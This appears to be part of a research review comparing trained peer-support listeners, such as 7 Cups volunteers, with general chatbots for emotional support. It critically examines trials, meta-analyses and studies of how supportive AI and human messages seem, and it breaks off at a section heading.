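The Ontario trial found a benefit. Hensel, Shaw and colleagues (2019), in *A Web-Based Mental Health Platform for Individuals Seeking Specialized Mental Health Care*, recruited 812 people from hospital mental health programmes. They gave 542 immediate access to the platform for three months and made the other 270 wait. At the end, PHQ-9 scores were 1.8 points lower with access (95% interval 0.8 to 2.9) and GAD-7 scores were 1.6 points lower (0.7 to 2.4). The main outcome, a measure of hope, confidence and willingness to seek help, improved by 5 points on a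 scale from 24 to 120.

These averages leave out everyone who did not return the final survey. Only 48% of the access group returned it, compared with 69% of the waiting list, who were reminded that access would follow. In the access group, respondents had also used the site more than nonrespondents. If the 282 missing people in that group improved by only 1.4 points on the PHQ-9, like the respondents who had logged in once or never, the group's average improvement would be about 2.3 points. Its advantage would then shrink to half a point if the missing people on the waiting list improved by 1.8 points, like the rest of that list.

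Participants logged in a median of two times in three months, and a fifth of them accounted for about four-fifths of all logins. People who logged in more often did not clearly improve more. Those who logged in two or three times improved by 5.0 points on the PHQ-9, and those who logged in ten times or more improved by 4.1. In *Extending access to a web-based mental health intervention*, Hensel, Shaw and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 112 volunteers from among the participants to keep access for another three months or to stop. Only 21 of the 55 who could continue did so, and the extra access brought no detectable benefit on the main outcome.

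The English trial was a harder test of Big White Wall because the control group also received an intervention, the National Health Service's free information website. *A Direct-to-Public Peer Support Program (Big White Wall) Versus Web-Based Information* (Morriss, Kaylor-Hughes and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. The researchers advertised on trams, on Facebook and through family doctors in Nottinghamshire, and randomly assigned 790 people with moderate symptoms to six months on Big White Wall or to the information website. Software ran the whole trial, from consent to follow-up.

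Only 131 people (16.6%) completed the main measure, a well-being questionnaire, at six weeks, far fewer than the 676 the trial needed. The groups did not differ significantly on well-being, depression or anxiety at any point. For depression at six weeks, the confidence interval ran from 0.9 PHQ-9 points in favour of Big White Wall to 2.4 in favour of the website, so the result is weak evidence about which was better. Only 57% of the people offered Big White Wall ever registered. Morriss and colleagues blame the lack of personal contact, which left participants with little sense of obligation and a poor idea of what the site could do for them. The researchers also had to turn away 1,149 people with severe depression or frequent thoughts of death or self-harm, although such people can use Big White Wall outside the trial.

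Panoply, an experimental platform from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked much like Koko, which Panoply's lead developer later co-founded. The helpers were other users and online workers paid 10 to 14 cents a reply, and the median response time was nine minutes. Before writing, each helper completed a three-to-five-minute lesson in one of three tasks: offering empathy, spotting a distortion in the user's thinking, or reappraisal, which meant suggesting a more hopeful way to see the situation. Users had to try reappraising their own situation before they could read other people's reappraisals.

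*Efficacy of a Web-Based, Crowdsourced Peer-To-Peer Cognitive Reappraisal Platform for Depression* (Morris, Schueller and Picard, 2015) compared three weeks of Panoply with a similar-looking site where people wrote about their troubles and nobody replied. Among the 166 people who finished, depression scores on a scale from 0 to 60 fell from 19.4 to 15.8 with Panoply and from 18.6 to 16.3 with writing alone. After adjusting for starting scores, the difference was one point in Panoply's favour, with an interval from 3.5 points in Panoply's favour to 1.4 points in favour of writing.

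Panoply did help more than writing among people who were already depressed or who seldom used reappraisal. Its advantage was about 5.5 points greater for depressed users than for the others. The benefit seemed to come from reappraisal, since users who got better at it tended to become less depressed. The trial therefore tested teaching a skill more than it tested listening. Users also practised the skill by answering other people's posts, so some of the benefit may have come from helping others rather than from being helped.

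A study in Singapore came closer to one-to-one listening by having students exchange anonymous letters with trained volunteers. Yeo, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *A Digital Peer Support Platform to Translate Online Peer Support*, assigned 100 university students to three weeks of letters on the Acceset platform or to a waiting list. A clinical psychologist and counsellors had taught 30 other students to write replies that would strengthen the recipient's sense of identity, sense of mattering to others, compassion and mindfulness. Assistants coded the replies and found that only those aimed at identity had improved after the training.

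The paper reports that the letters reduced symptoms, but it bases this on an unfair comparison. It compares the treated group's score after three weeks (7.15, on a combined measure of depression and anxiety) with the waiting-list group's score before the trial began (11.75). By week three, the waiting-list group's score had also fallen, by 3.6 points to 8.13. The treated group's score fell by 3.0 points, from 10.16. Unless the waiting-list group had already begun exchanging letters by then, the trial provides no evidence that the letters reduced symptoms more than the passage of time did.

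None of these trials measured relief straight after a single conversation. A study of live group chats on Supportiv comes closest, but it had no untreated group. In 699 chats with people aged 65 or over, Dana and colleagues found that loneliness and optimism, as GPT-4 scored them from the messages, had improved significantly after eight or nine minutes. After about 20 minutes, results were better in chats with other users present than in those with the moderator alone. But the loneliness analysis included only chats that began with a high loneliness score, and scores chosen for being high tend to fall even without support.

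### Pooled results

*Digital peer support interventions for people with mental health conditions* (Croke, Tyler and colleagues, 2026), the newest meta-analysis of online peer support, reviewed 29 controlled studies with 5,825 participants. The average effect was 0.28 standard deviations for depression (95% interval 0.14 to 0.42) and 0.47 for anxiety (0.27 to 0.68). Support from peers alone had a larger effect on depression (0.36) than support that also involved professionals (0.24), but the difference was not statistically significant.

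These averages cover a wide range of programmes. "Peer" in this review means someone with experience of mental illness, which 7 Cups listeners need not have. About half the programmes also involved professionals, and some added meetings or telephone calls. Ten of the 29 studies compared the support with a waiting list, two with no treatment, and the rest with usual care or a little more. Croke and colleagues judged 13 of the studies to be at high risk of bias, but leaving those out barely changed the results. The effect on depression was still 0.21 after a year or more, but that estimate comes from only five studies, all of programmes that involved professionals and mostly for people with psychotic disorders.

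An earlier meta-analysis, *The effects of digital peer support interventions on physical and mental health* (Yeo, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025), pooled 73 studies of mental health and found a larger average effect of 0.53. Informal support between peers had an effect of 0.74, and support from trained peers had an effect of 0.37. The two kinds of support came from different studies with different participants, so the gap does not mean that training makes people worse at helping.

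There are also reasons to distrust the overall effect of 0.53. Yeo and colleagues included studies that only measured people before and after, so natural recovery was counted as a benefit. When they divided the studies by type of platform, every type had an effect between 0.12 and 0.42, and an ordinary average of those effects could not reach 0.53. Benefits for mental health also weakened at later follow-ups.

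Reviews that include face-to-face support are less encouraging, except for new mothers. *The effectiveness, implementation, and experiences of peer support approaches for mental health*, a review of earlier reviews, describes two meta-analyses that found a benefit for depression around childbirth. Three others, covering adults and adolescents with a range of mental health problems, found no effect on depression by the time the support ended. The mothers in the 7 Cups study may therefore have belonged to one of the groups that peer support helps most.

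Results for young people in poorer countries are somewhat better. *Youth peer-based mental health programmes and supports in low- and middle-income countries* found fairly consistent benefits for depression across five studies of peer counselling, and less consistent results for anxiety. In the two high-quality trials that randomly assigned individuals, the effects were small to moderate, and only one effect, on depression at three months, was statistically significant.

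### What a chatbot has to match

Only the Texas trial tested something close to plain listening, and even there the calls also provided regular company and some practical help.

| Study | Live? | Helpers' training | One-to-one? | Can listening be separated from the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumel and colleagues, 7 Cups | Yes | Online listening course plus a course on mood disorders around childbirth | Mostly | No; self-help, a coach and usual care |
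| Kahlon and colleagues, Texas | Yes, by telephone | One hour | Yes | Largely, but not from regular company |
| Hernández-López and colleagues, Spain | Yes, by telephone | 25 hours | Yes | Partly; the script included reminiscence and encouragement to change |
| Hensel and colleagues, Ontario | Mostly not | None for members; professional moderators | Mostly not | No; courses and moderators |
| Morriss and colleagues, England | Mostly not | None for members; professional moderators | Mostly not | No; courses and moderators |
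| Morris and colleagues, Panoply | No | Three to five minutes per task | No, several people replied | No; reappraisal exercises |
| Yeo and colleagues, Singapore | No, by letter | Taught by a psychologist and counsellors | Yes | Partly; replies aimed to build particular qualities |

The best available estimate is therefore that briefly trained listeners reduce PHQ-8 scores by about 1.5 points (effect size 0.31) and GAD-7 scores by about 1.8 points (0.35) after four weeks, compared with no contact. The pooled effects are similar, at 0.28 for online peer support on depression and 0.37 for trained peers on mental health, though they combine different programmes and comparators. A small benefit is plausible, but the evidence for it is moderate at best.

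It is much less clear whether listeners help more than some other use of the same time. Only two trials, Panoply and the English trial of Big White Wall, gave the control group something to do. Neither found an overall advantage in depression, although the English trial lost too many participants to be conclusive. A chatbot tested against a diary task or an information website would face a comparison in which written peer support has not yet shown an overall advantage.

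The Texas figures may also be too high or too low for a platform such as 7 Cups. The Texas participants heard a human voice, and the same person called them for a month, whereas a 7 Cups user types to a stranger and may never talk to that listener again. But most of the participants began with mild symptoms or none, which left little room for improvement. People who seek out a listener are likely to be more distressed, so they could gain more, or they could need more help than a listener can give.

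This uncertainty makes it hard to set a margin for a non-inferiority trial. The interval for depression in the Texas trial starts at 0.2 points. Axelsson describes a safeguard that caps the margin at half that lower limit. A chatbot could then fall short of the listeners by only 0.1 points, and a trial would need roughly 30,000 people per group. A better first step would be to randomly assign people to a 7 Cups listener or a waiting list. If the true effect is about 0.3, about 175 people per group would be enough to detect it. Adding a chatbot group would show whether the chatbot also beats waiting.

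## What listener training teaches and what chatbots do without it

The argument that chatbots can match trained listeners starts from the premise that chatbots show the skills listeners learn. In short written exchanges, they mostly do, by the standards of listener courses. It is less clear whether trained listeners follow those standards themselves, or whether following them relieves distress.

### Inside a listener course

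*Learning to Become a Volunteer Counselor* (Yao, Zhu and Kraut, 2022) describes the 7 Cups training course, which one of the three researchers took. Trainees work through text, images and videos on active listening, then take a test on how they would apply the skills to a given situation. They then have a short practice chat with a bot that plays a client. They pick each reply from a list, and the course explains why the choice was right or wrong. Finally, they swear an oath to act with compassion. Because the test is multiple choice, people can finish in less than the intended hour.

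Baumel and colleagues list role-play as part of the course, presumably meaning the bot chat. If so, trainees can qualify without writing a supportive sentence of their own. The test chat for the "verified" badge is more demanding, because another listener reads and answers what the candidate writes.

Most listener training courses teach the same main skills. The examples in the table are invented replies to someone whose partner has just moved out.

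| Skill | What the listener does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reflecting | Gives back what the person has said | "She left on Sunday, and you haven't told anyone yet." |
| Asking open questions | Asks something that "yes" or "no" cannot answer | "What have the evenings been like?" |
| Naming feelings | Offers a word for an emotion, which the person can correct | "That sounds lonely, and maybe a bit humiliating." |
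| Holding back advice | Makes suggestions only if the person wants them | "Would it help to plan what to say to her, or would you rather just talk?" |
| Referring on | Points to other services when a problem is beyond a listener | "I'm not trained to help with this, but this crisis line is." |

The 7 Cups course teaches trainees to reflect by repeating the facts they have just heard, which shows that they are listening and draws out more of the story. Open questions are meant to help the listener understand and to keep the conversation focused. Listeners are not supposed to diagnose, so they can say that someone sounds exhausted but not that the person has depression.

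The rule on advice allows some suggestions. 7 Cups bases its course partly on motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change. In that method, giving orders is a mistake, but a suggestion is acceptable if the person has asked for it or agreed to hear it. Baumel and Schueller describe an extra course on mood disorders around childbirth that goes further, teaching listeners to encourage walks in the sun and small meals.

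Other services train their volunteers for longer. Yao and colleagues mention a 14-hour workshop that many crisis lines use to teach volunteers to help people at risk of suicide. Togetherall's *Trained Peers* describes a ten-week online course, supervised by the company's clinical team, for members who want to support others.

### Principles and fixed wording

The 7 Cups course teaches principles, and listeners choose their own wording. One of the 20 experienced listeners whom Yao and colleagues interviewed found the lessons easy but then struggled to put understanding and friendliness into words. General chatbots also compose each reply from broad guidance, but they are best at fluent wording.

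When someone mentions suicide, 7 Cups requires the listener to send a set message and then leave the chat. The message explains that the listener is not trained to help with this and directs the person to crisis services. Eleven of the 20 interviewees had faced this situation. Five followed the rule strictly, four adapted it and two strongly objected to it. One listener used her own words because she thought the official message would make the person feel more alone. Another stayed until the person had agreed to contact a crisis service.

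A scripted chatbot would send the set message every time. This predictability is an advantage only if the message is good. The listeners who changed it believed they were being kinder, but they had no reliable way to find out whether they were right.

### What listeners do after the course

Most interviewees said they had learned mainly by trial and error, and only four mentioned taking any of the optional further modules. Listeners cannot watch one another's chats, and Yao and colleagues report that listeners could not see their own star ratings, which in any case would not have shown which reply went wrong.

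In *Modeling Motivational Interviewing Strategies On An Online Peer-to-Peer Counseling Platform*, Shah, Holt and colleagues (2022) labelled 14,797 messages from 7 Cups listeners in 734 chats, then trained software to apply the same labels to 63,012 chats that users had rated. Some kinds of message were more common in chats rated four or five stars than in those rated three or fewer.

Yang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Digital Support Effective?*, used symptom questionnaires instead of ratings. They studied a large, unnamed platform where volunteers also have about an hour's training. More than 74,000 of its users had answered the first two questions of the PHQ-9 at least twice. The researchers matched people on age, starting score and past use of the platform. Those who chatted with a volunteer between questionnaires scored 0.13 points lower on the second questionnaire than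 those who did not, a very small difference on a scale of 0 to 6.

The first two columns of results in the table come from Shah and colleagues, and the last comes from Yang and colleagues, whose categories differ slightly. Each message could have up to three labels.

| What the listener did | Share of messages | Link with users' ratings | Link with later depression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked an open question | 17% | None | None (all questions together) |
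| Asked a closed question | 13% | None clear | None (all questions together) |
| Tried to persuade, with permission | 13% | Higher | Slightly worse |
| Reflected | 11% | Higher | Slightly better |
| Shared personal experience | 11% | None | Not measured separately |
| Expressed sympathy | 10% | None | Slightly worse |
| Affirmed a strength or effort | 2% | Higher | None |
| Gave information | 2% | None | Slightly worse |
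| Stressed the person's own choice | 1% | None clear | Slightly better |

Trained listeners apparently tried to persuade people slightly more often than they reflected. These were among the labels annotators agreed on least, so the order could easily be wrong, but persuasion is clearly common. Experience doesn't bring listeners closer to the course either. Shah and colleagues found that volunteers with at least a year and 500 sessions behind them had come to use open questions, affirmation and persuasion more often, and reflection less often.

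*Finding Your Voice* (2019) found that the language of Crisis Text Line volunteers also shifted systematically over their first 120 conversations after training. The service assigns each conversation, so the shifts cannot come from volunteers choosing whom to talk to.

No technique, including reflection, had more than a tiny link with symptoms. When someone received one standard deviation more reflection than average, their later depression score was only 0.02 points lower. People whose listeners had completed more optional modules were no less depressed afterwards, and their anxiety was slightly worse.

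Cause and effect are probably reversed in some of these links. A person in despair draws more sympathy from a listener and is also likely to score badly two weeks later. Yang and colleagues suggest that less confident listeners may take more modules. The software also counted techniques without judging whether the listener used them well. The results therefore do not show that sympathy or training does harm, but they give little reason to think more of either brings much relief.

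### Practising on simulated clients

Everyone in those two studies had already taken the course, so neither can show how training changes what people write. Two randomised experiments provide better evidence of this, although they tested practice with language models rather than a platform's own course.

For *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) recruited 968 US adults from the general public. Each had three four-minute text chats with a language model playing someone with a problem, such as a lost job or a relative with cancer. Between chats, some received personal feedback from an AI coach, some watched two videos totaling 90 seconds, some had both and some had neither.

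A separate language model scored the participants' messages. Participants gained points for encouraging the other person to say more, validating feelings and showing understanding, and lost points for giving unsolicited advice, dismissing feelings and turning the conversation to themselves. Compared with no training, the videos raised the overall score by 0.55 standard deviations, the coach by 0.98 and the combination by 1.26. The videos reduced unsolicited advice about as much as the coach did, but the coach was much better at getting people to ask questions, which seems to take more practice than holding back advice.

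The improvement is less obvious to human readers. When 150 people compared pairs of conversations, they usually chose the higher-scoring one if the gap was wide, but did no better than chance when the gap was one point. The coach raised scores by about 2.9 points, and Kumar and colleagues say an observer would prefer the later conversation about two-thirds of the time. But their statistical model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time at a gap of one point and 65% at five, which implies about 58% at 2.9.

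Practice without feedback can make people worse listeners. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, recruited 94 novices with an interest in counselling and less than a year's experience. Each spent ten minutes with a client played by GPT-4o, practised with a second simulated client for 20 minutes, and then spent ten minutes with a third. During the practice, one randomly chosen group could read comments on their replies from a language model trained on feedback approved by therapy supervisors.

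Between the first chat and the last, the share of messages that showed strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points in the group without comments and rose by 5.4 points in the group with them. The rise alone could be due to chance, but the difference between the groups is clear (effect size 0.72). The group with comments also reflected more and asked better questions than before, but it did not improve significantly more than the other group on either skill, so the comments may not have caused those gains.

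Poorly judged suggestions fell by nearly six points in both groups. Louie and colleagues think this was because the simulated clients, which counselling experts had helped to write, were designed to resist suggestions. The clients responded no better to warm messages than to cold ones, so the novices had no reason to keep being warm. Novices who received no comments became more confident in their listening skills even though their empathy declined.

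Like this group, 7 Cups listeners practise a great deal with little feedback. Real people probably reward warmth more than the simulated clients did, which may protect listeners from the same decline. In both experiments, a language model played the person in distress and the final test came within the same session, so neither experiment can show whether training lasts into real chats or helps the people seeking support.

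### How chatbots do on the same test

Kumar and colleagues also had four general models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) take the supporter's role in 100 conversations each. The models scored highly. Human participants generally did not, and they overestimated their own performance. After their chats, 74% believed they had encouraged the other person to say more and 87% believed they had shown understanding. According to the scoring model, 18% and 9% had. Participants' ratings of their own general empathy were almost unrelated to their scores.

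This supports a narrow version of the premise, that in short chats general chatbots show the skills taught in a listener course better than most members of the public do. The experiment did not compare chatbots with 7 Cups listeners, who have had more training than most of the participants and far more practice. Chatbots might still outscore these listeners, given how often listeners try to persuade, but this experiment can't show whether they would.

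The scoring also favours the chatbots in some ways. A language model scored the conversations, and the human readers who checked its judgement saw only conversations with human supporters. The simulated people in distress had instructions to act as if they wanted to feel heard, so advice was bound to be unwelcome. The conversations lasted four minutes, whereas the median chat on the platform Yang and colleagues studied lasted 23 minutes. A supporter who asks good questions for four minutes may run out of them in a 20-minute chat and turn to solutions.

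Chatbots seem to turn to solutions sooner when nobody has asked them just to listen. Kumar and colleagues describe earlier research in which language models' empathetic replies often opened with sympathy or a paraphrase and continued with advice, information or more paraphrase. The same sequence appeared in 12.5% of the human conversations. Louie and colleagues cite research in which models with only a basic prompt behaved in ways typical of low-quality therapy. A chatbot can therefore have a listener's skills but not use them unless its instructions call for them.

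The four models also repeated themselves. Kumar and colleagues measured how much each message differed from the most similar message another supporter wrote in response to the same problem, where 0 means the two are practically identical. The models averaged about 0.2, compared with 0.44 for random human conversations and between 0.35 and 0.38 for the best tenth of human conversations. Good support is evidently somewhat uniform whoever writes it, but the models' messages were much more uniform. Because the study compared separate conversations about the same problem, a person who uses a chatbot once would not notice the repetition, though someone who returns every week with the same problem might.

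### Whether the trained style is the better one

Professionals and trained peers do not agree on what a good reply is. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025), a study from Singapore, 12 trained peer supporters chatted with a distressed client played by GPT-4o. Six professionals, including counsellors, a clinical psychologist and a medical social worker, then reviewed the recordings. They repeatedly objected that the supporters had missed signs of distress and given advice too early.

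The supporters could see AI-written suggestions as they typed, which may have contributed to some of the faults. The professionals may also have applied the wrong standard. Sim and colleagues stress that peer support has its own values, such as equality and respect for each other's experiences, and that reflecting by rote can seem insincere.

In an invented example of how the standards differ, a man writes that his employer has passed him over for promotion again, that he has told his wife he is fine and that he no longer sees the point in any of it. A peer supporter replies, "Same thing happened to me, twice. I moved teams in the end and it was the best thing I ever did. Could you look at other departments?" By the values of peer support, this is a good reply because it is warm and honest and gives him a reason to hope.

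A professional would probably object that "any of it" could mean his job or his life, and that the reply contains no question to find out which. It also offers a solution before he has said what the setback means to him. A reply closer to the professional standard would be: "You've been passed over again, and you're keeping it from your wife too. When you say there's no point in any of it, do you mean work, or does it go further than that?"

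A general chatbot might write: "I'm so sorry, that's a lot to carry alone. If you ever have thoughts of ending your life, please contact a crisis line. As for work, you could ask your manager what would have made the difference this time." The professional would credit it for noticing the ambiguous phrase, but would want it to ask what he meant. On the scale that Kumar and colleagues used, the reply would gain points for validating his feelings, lose some for unsolicited advice and gain none for encouragement, because it doesn't invite him to say more. But if he meant only his job and wanted to know what to do next, this would be the most useful of the three replies.

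Some evidence supports the objection to advice. Yao and colleagues cite research in which clients felt disempowered or silenced when therapists gave advice or made decisions for them. Yang and colleagues found that even persuasion with permission was associated with slightly worse depression and anxiety, although this may be because people who were already doing worse received more of it.

Other evidence supports giving advice. Users of 7 Cups gave higher ratings to chats that contained more persuasion. Yang and colleagues mention a study of an online breast cancer community in which people who came for emotional support were satisfied whether they received that or information. The trials of human support don't favour pure listening either, because teaching people to plan rewarding activities or rethink a problem also seemed to help some of them.

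One novice in the experiment by Louie and colleagues defended giving suggestions by saying, "I do not want to leave them with nothing, and nowhere to go." A strict ban on advice does not address this concern, but a listener or chatbot can give good advice without imposing it by first asking whether someone wants ideas or company. Scoring systems that count all unsolicited advice as a fault will still underrate a supporter who correctly guesses that someone wants help with a practical problem.

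Yang and colleagues also raise the possibility that technique hardly matters. People may feel better mainly because they have put their trouble into words for someone. If so, the listener's job is to be an audience and keep them talking. A chatbot rated highly for empathy would then provide little extra relief, except by encouraging people to write more, and how much it helped would depend largely on whether a machine counts as an audience.

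## How supportive the messages seem when the author is unknown

Readers usually prefer a chatbot's supportive messages to a person's when they do not know who wrote them, even if the person is a trained crisis volunteer. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which all 19 effects favoured AI, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. This supports the second premise of the argument for parity, that recipients find chatbots' messages at least as supportive as human listeners'. However, readers in these comparisons often judge messages meant for someone else, and the human writers are seldom trained listeners.

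### Replies from crisis-line volunteers

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) made the closest comparison with trained people in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. They prepared ten short first-person accounts, five of bad experiences and five of good ones. Five volunteers from the Distress Centres of Greater Toronto, who are trained to take crisis calls, wrote a reply to each account. GPT-4, used as a general chatbot, produced five replies to each.

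Readers recruited online saw one human reply and one AI reply to the same account. They rated each reply's compassion from 1 to 5, then picked the better reply. In the first two of the four experiments, the human writers were laypeople instead of crisis volunteers. Graduate students and research assistants ranked replies from ten laypeople to find the five most compassionate writers.

| Experiment | Human writers | Readers | AI's lead in compassion, source hidden | AI's lead in compassion, source shown |
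|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected laypeople | 54 | 0.58 | – |
| 2 | Selected laypeople | 197 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 3 | Crisis volunteers | 247 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 4 | Crisis volunteers | 58 | – | 0.50 |

In the third experiment, readers chose GPT-4's reply over the volunteer's 74% of the time when they did not know the source and 62% of the time when they saw accurate labels. The labels cut GPT-4's lead in compassion by more than half but did not remove it.

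In the fourth experiment, which labelled every reply, raters also judged how understanding, validating and caring the replies were. GPT-4 scored higher on all three, with the largest gap on caring (3.24 against 2.69). Its lead in compassion was consistently larger for bad experiences than for good ones, and bad experiences are what people usually bring to a peer-support platform.

The crisis volunteers did no better than the selected laypeople. Ovsyannikova and colleagues suggest that time pressure and competing demands may limit what trained responders can express. A simpler explanation is that the volunteers normally talk to callers but had to write for this study. The laypeople also had an advantage because the researchers kept only the best half of them. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether training helps.

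The small number of volunteers is a bigger problem. The 247 readers give a fairly precise estimate for these five writers, but not for crisis volunteers in general, and recruiting more readers would not change that. Suppose volunteers' average compassion ratings have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, an invented figure. The average of five volunteers then has a standard error of 0.4 ÷ √5 = 0.18. With so few writers, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors, or about 0.5 points, either side. The lead of 0.83 points with the source hidden would still be clear despite this extra uncertainty, but the lead of 0.38 with labels might not be.

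### Why practical suggestions mattered

Part of the chatbots' advantage seems to come from giving people something specific to do. The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) describes five studies, with 1,233 participants, that compared people's supportive messages with those of three general chatbots (Gemini 1.5 Pro, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). All the messages responded to everyday scenarios, such as missing a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house, and readers weren't told who had written them.

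In scenarios involving anger or fear, readers found the chatbots' messages more supportive than people's and felt more positive after reading them. For sadness, human and chatbot messages worked equally well. The result for sadness matters for peer support because low mood is one of the main things listeners are supposed to relieve.

The researchers then tested two explanations for the chatbots' lead. Adding or removing validation (acknowledging the person's feelings) did not change how helpful the messages were. Specific suggestions that people could act on made them feel better, whether a human or a chatbot had written them. *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, apparently an earlier, four-study version of the same paper, reports tests of validation with 196 people and of practical suggestions with 188.

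Two invented replies to the untidy-house scenario show the contrast. One says, "I completely understand why you're angry. Anyone would be." The other says, "Before you message your housemates, take ten slow breaths. Then write down the one thing you most want them to change, and ask for only that tonight." Listener courses teach something close to the first reply and discourage the second unless the person has asked for advice.

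Validation may still matter. A message can sound kind without an explicit statement about feelings, and in the earlier version of the paper, readers' sense of being supported predicted how much better they felt. The scenarios may also have suited advice. Unlike an untidy house, a bereavement has no obvious practical remedy, which might explain why the chatbots had no lead on sadness. Advice is also easier to accept for an imagined problem than for a real one that the reader has spent weeks trying to fix.

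Sarah Walker, one of the researchers, points out that a person who suggests a walk may also come along. Friends have this advantage over chatbots, but volunteers on an anonymous platform can't come along either.

### Answers written by therapists

Even licensed therapists' answers seemed less supportive than chatbots' in one study. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) took 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public forum where licensed therapists answer questions about mental health. It paired a therapist's answer to each question with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama, all used without special instructions. 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists each rated answers to three questions. The survey invitation did not mention AI.

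Both groups rated the AI answers higher for clarity, relevance, supportiveness and respect, and liked them more overall. The therapists also found them more professionally acceptable. The evidence from therapists is weaker because there were only 23 of them, and many of their results would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

The source of the messages was not as well hidden as intended. When Wang and colleagues later asked participants to guess, between 45% and 60% correctly identified the source of both answers to a question, compared with 16% expected by chance. People who could tell the difference did not rate the AI answers significantly lower. The Manchester researchers also report that many participants guessed correctly and that this did not reduce the benefit. Guessing correctly still differs from being told, because a reader who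 only suspects a machine can give the writer the benefit of the doubt.

Despite the high ratings, 76% of the public said they would rather seek help from a human therapist, and 9% from a chatbot. Of the therapists, 70% said they were extremely unlikely to recommend chatbots for the sort of advice given in a therapy session. Participants apparently thought that good help requires more than a well-written answer. The forum answers were also closer to public information than to therapy, and they are even weaker evidence about live chats with a volunteer.

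### Onlookers and the person in distress

Someone in distress may judge a message differently from an onlooker because they know what they left out of their account, what they have already tried and what they hoped to hear. Kumar and Poungpeth, who later led the test of the AI coach, measured this difference with colleagues in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025). They had experts, online workers and language models rate 200 text conversations. In some of these conversations, the people seeking support had already rated the replies they received.

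The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On qualities such as feeling understood or cared for, median agreement with recipients was 0.33 for online workers and 0.11 for experts. Neither group is a good substitute for the recipient, and expertise seems to reduce agreement. But the online workers' higher agreement may be misleading, because both they and the recipients may give generous ratings out of politeness.

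Online workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 qualities. In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts considered this dismissive, but one online worker marked it as validating. Language models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Automated scores for listening skill may therefore predict what an expert would think of a chat without measuring whether the recipient felt heard.

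Chatbots have also done well when recipients are the judges, though the comparison was not with trained listeners. In *Exploring human and AI emotional support through reframing of negative situations*, Li, Herderich and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people trained in reappraisal, the skill that Panoply taught. In one experiment, people described a distressing situation of their own, received a reappraisal in real time from a human or GPT-4, and rated GPT-4's more highly. For reappraisal, this answers the objection about relying on onlookers' ratings, but a listener would normally spend longer hearing about the problem before suggesting another way to see it.

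Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked 148 people to describe six situations from their own lives and choose a human or AI reply to each. Hours later, 140 of them returned to read replies to one or two of their situations. On a seven-point scale, they rated GPT-4o's replies 0.26 points higher than those of human strangers, both for empathy and for making them feel heard. The test was not blind, because participants had chosen each source and knew which one they were reading. The result still suggests that AI's lead is small when the problem is the reader's own.

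The size of the AI's lead may depend on how readers see the replies. In another experiment, Wenger and colleagues reused situations and replies from Ovsyannikova and colleagues' research, including some replies by crisis volunteers. They asked 195 students to imagine themselves in each situation, choose a source and read a single reply. The AI led by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, or 3% of its range. In the original experiments, where readers saw both replies with labels, the AI led by 7% to 12% of the range. Seeing two replies together probably makes people notice differences they would otherwise overlook, and people on peer-support platforms don't read a chatbot's reply alongside the listener's. But letting the students choose the source may also have narrowed the gap.

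### Length, polish and effort

Chatbots often write more than people do, and readers may take length as a sign of care. The length differences Wang and colleagues report imply that a randomly chosen answer from ChatGPT or Llama would be longer than a therapist's about 98% of the time, compared with about 83% for Gemini. Among people who had never had therapy, Gemini's advantage over the therapists was clearly smaller than ChatGPT's. This could be because longer answers got higher ratings, but the models also differed in other ways.

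Length cannot fully explain why readers find chatbots' replies more empathic. Gueorguieva and colleagues hired freelance writers with a background in psychology to answer 101 Reddit posts. The writers' replies averaged 234 words, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's, while Qwen2.5's averaged 166 and Llama 3.1's averaged 147. Readers still found all three models' replies more empathic than the writers', with an effect size of about 0.4 for each.

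Polish is harder to separate from support because clear, considerate wording is part of both. Participants called the AI answers clearer, even though a standard readability formula scored the therapists' forum answers as easier to read. Polish therefore can't be just easy words and short sentences, and organisation and completeness may matter more.

Human writers may also have little time or reason to try hard. Li and colleagues tested this by offering people money for better reappraisals, in a study originally titled *Skill but not Effort Drive GPT Overperformance over Humans in Cognitive Reframing*. The people offered money spent longer on the task, but the gap with GPT-4 did not narrow. This is good evidence that lack of effort doesn't explain the gap, at least for reappraisal. However, payment may not produce the same effort as concern for a particular person, and a volunteer who has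 talked to someone for half an hour knows more about them than a paid writer who has read one paragraph.

The result depends heavily on who the human writers are. In the first two experiments by Wenger and colleagues, five undergraduate assistants each wrote 40 replies, enough to tire most people. GPT-4o scored between 0.8 and 0.9 points out of seven higher than they did. Its lead fell to about 0.2 against the selected laypeople and crisis volunteers. Some of this fall could come from the different situations, half of which were happy, but comparing a chatbot with average or tired writers clearly overstates its advantage.

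On Koko, a person can also receive several replies and take comfort from the best of them. If ratings of human replies follow a normal distribution, the better of two random replies is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the human mean, and the best of three is 0.85 above it. The average AI advantage in the meta-analysis was 0.54 standard deviations. By this rough calculation, the better of two human replies would match a typical AI reply, and the best of three would beat it. The calculation favors the humans because some of the spread in ratings comes from differences between readers, not replies. It also assumes that a poor reply does no harm to someone who also receives a good one.

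### A single reply and a conversation

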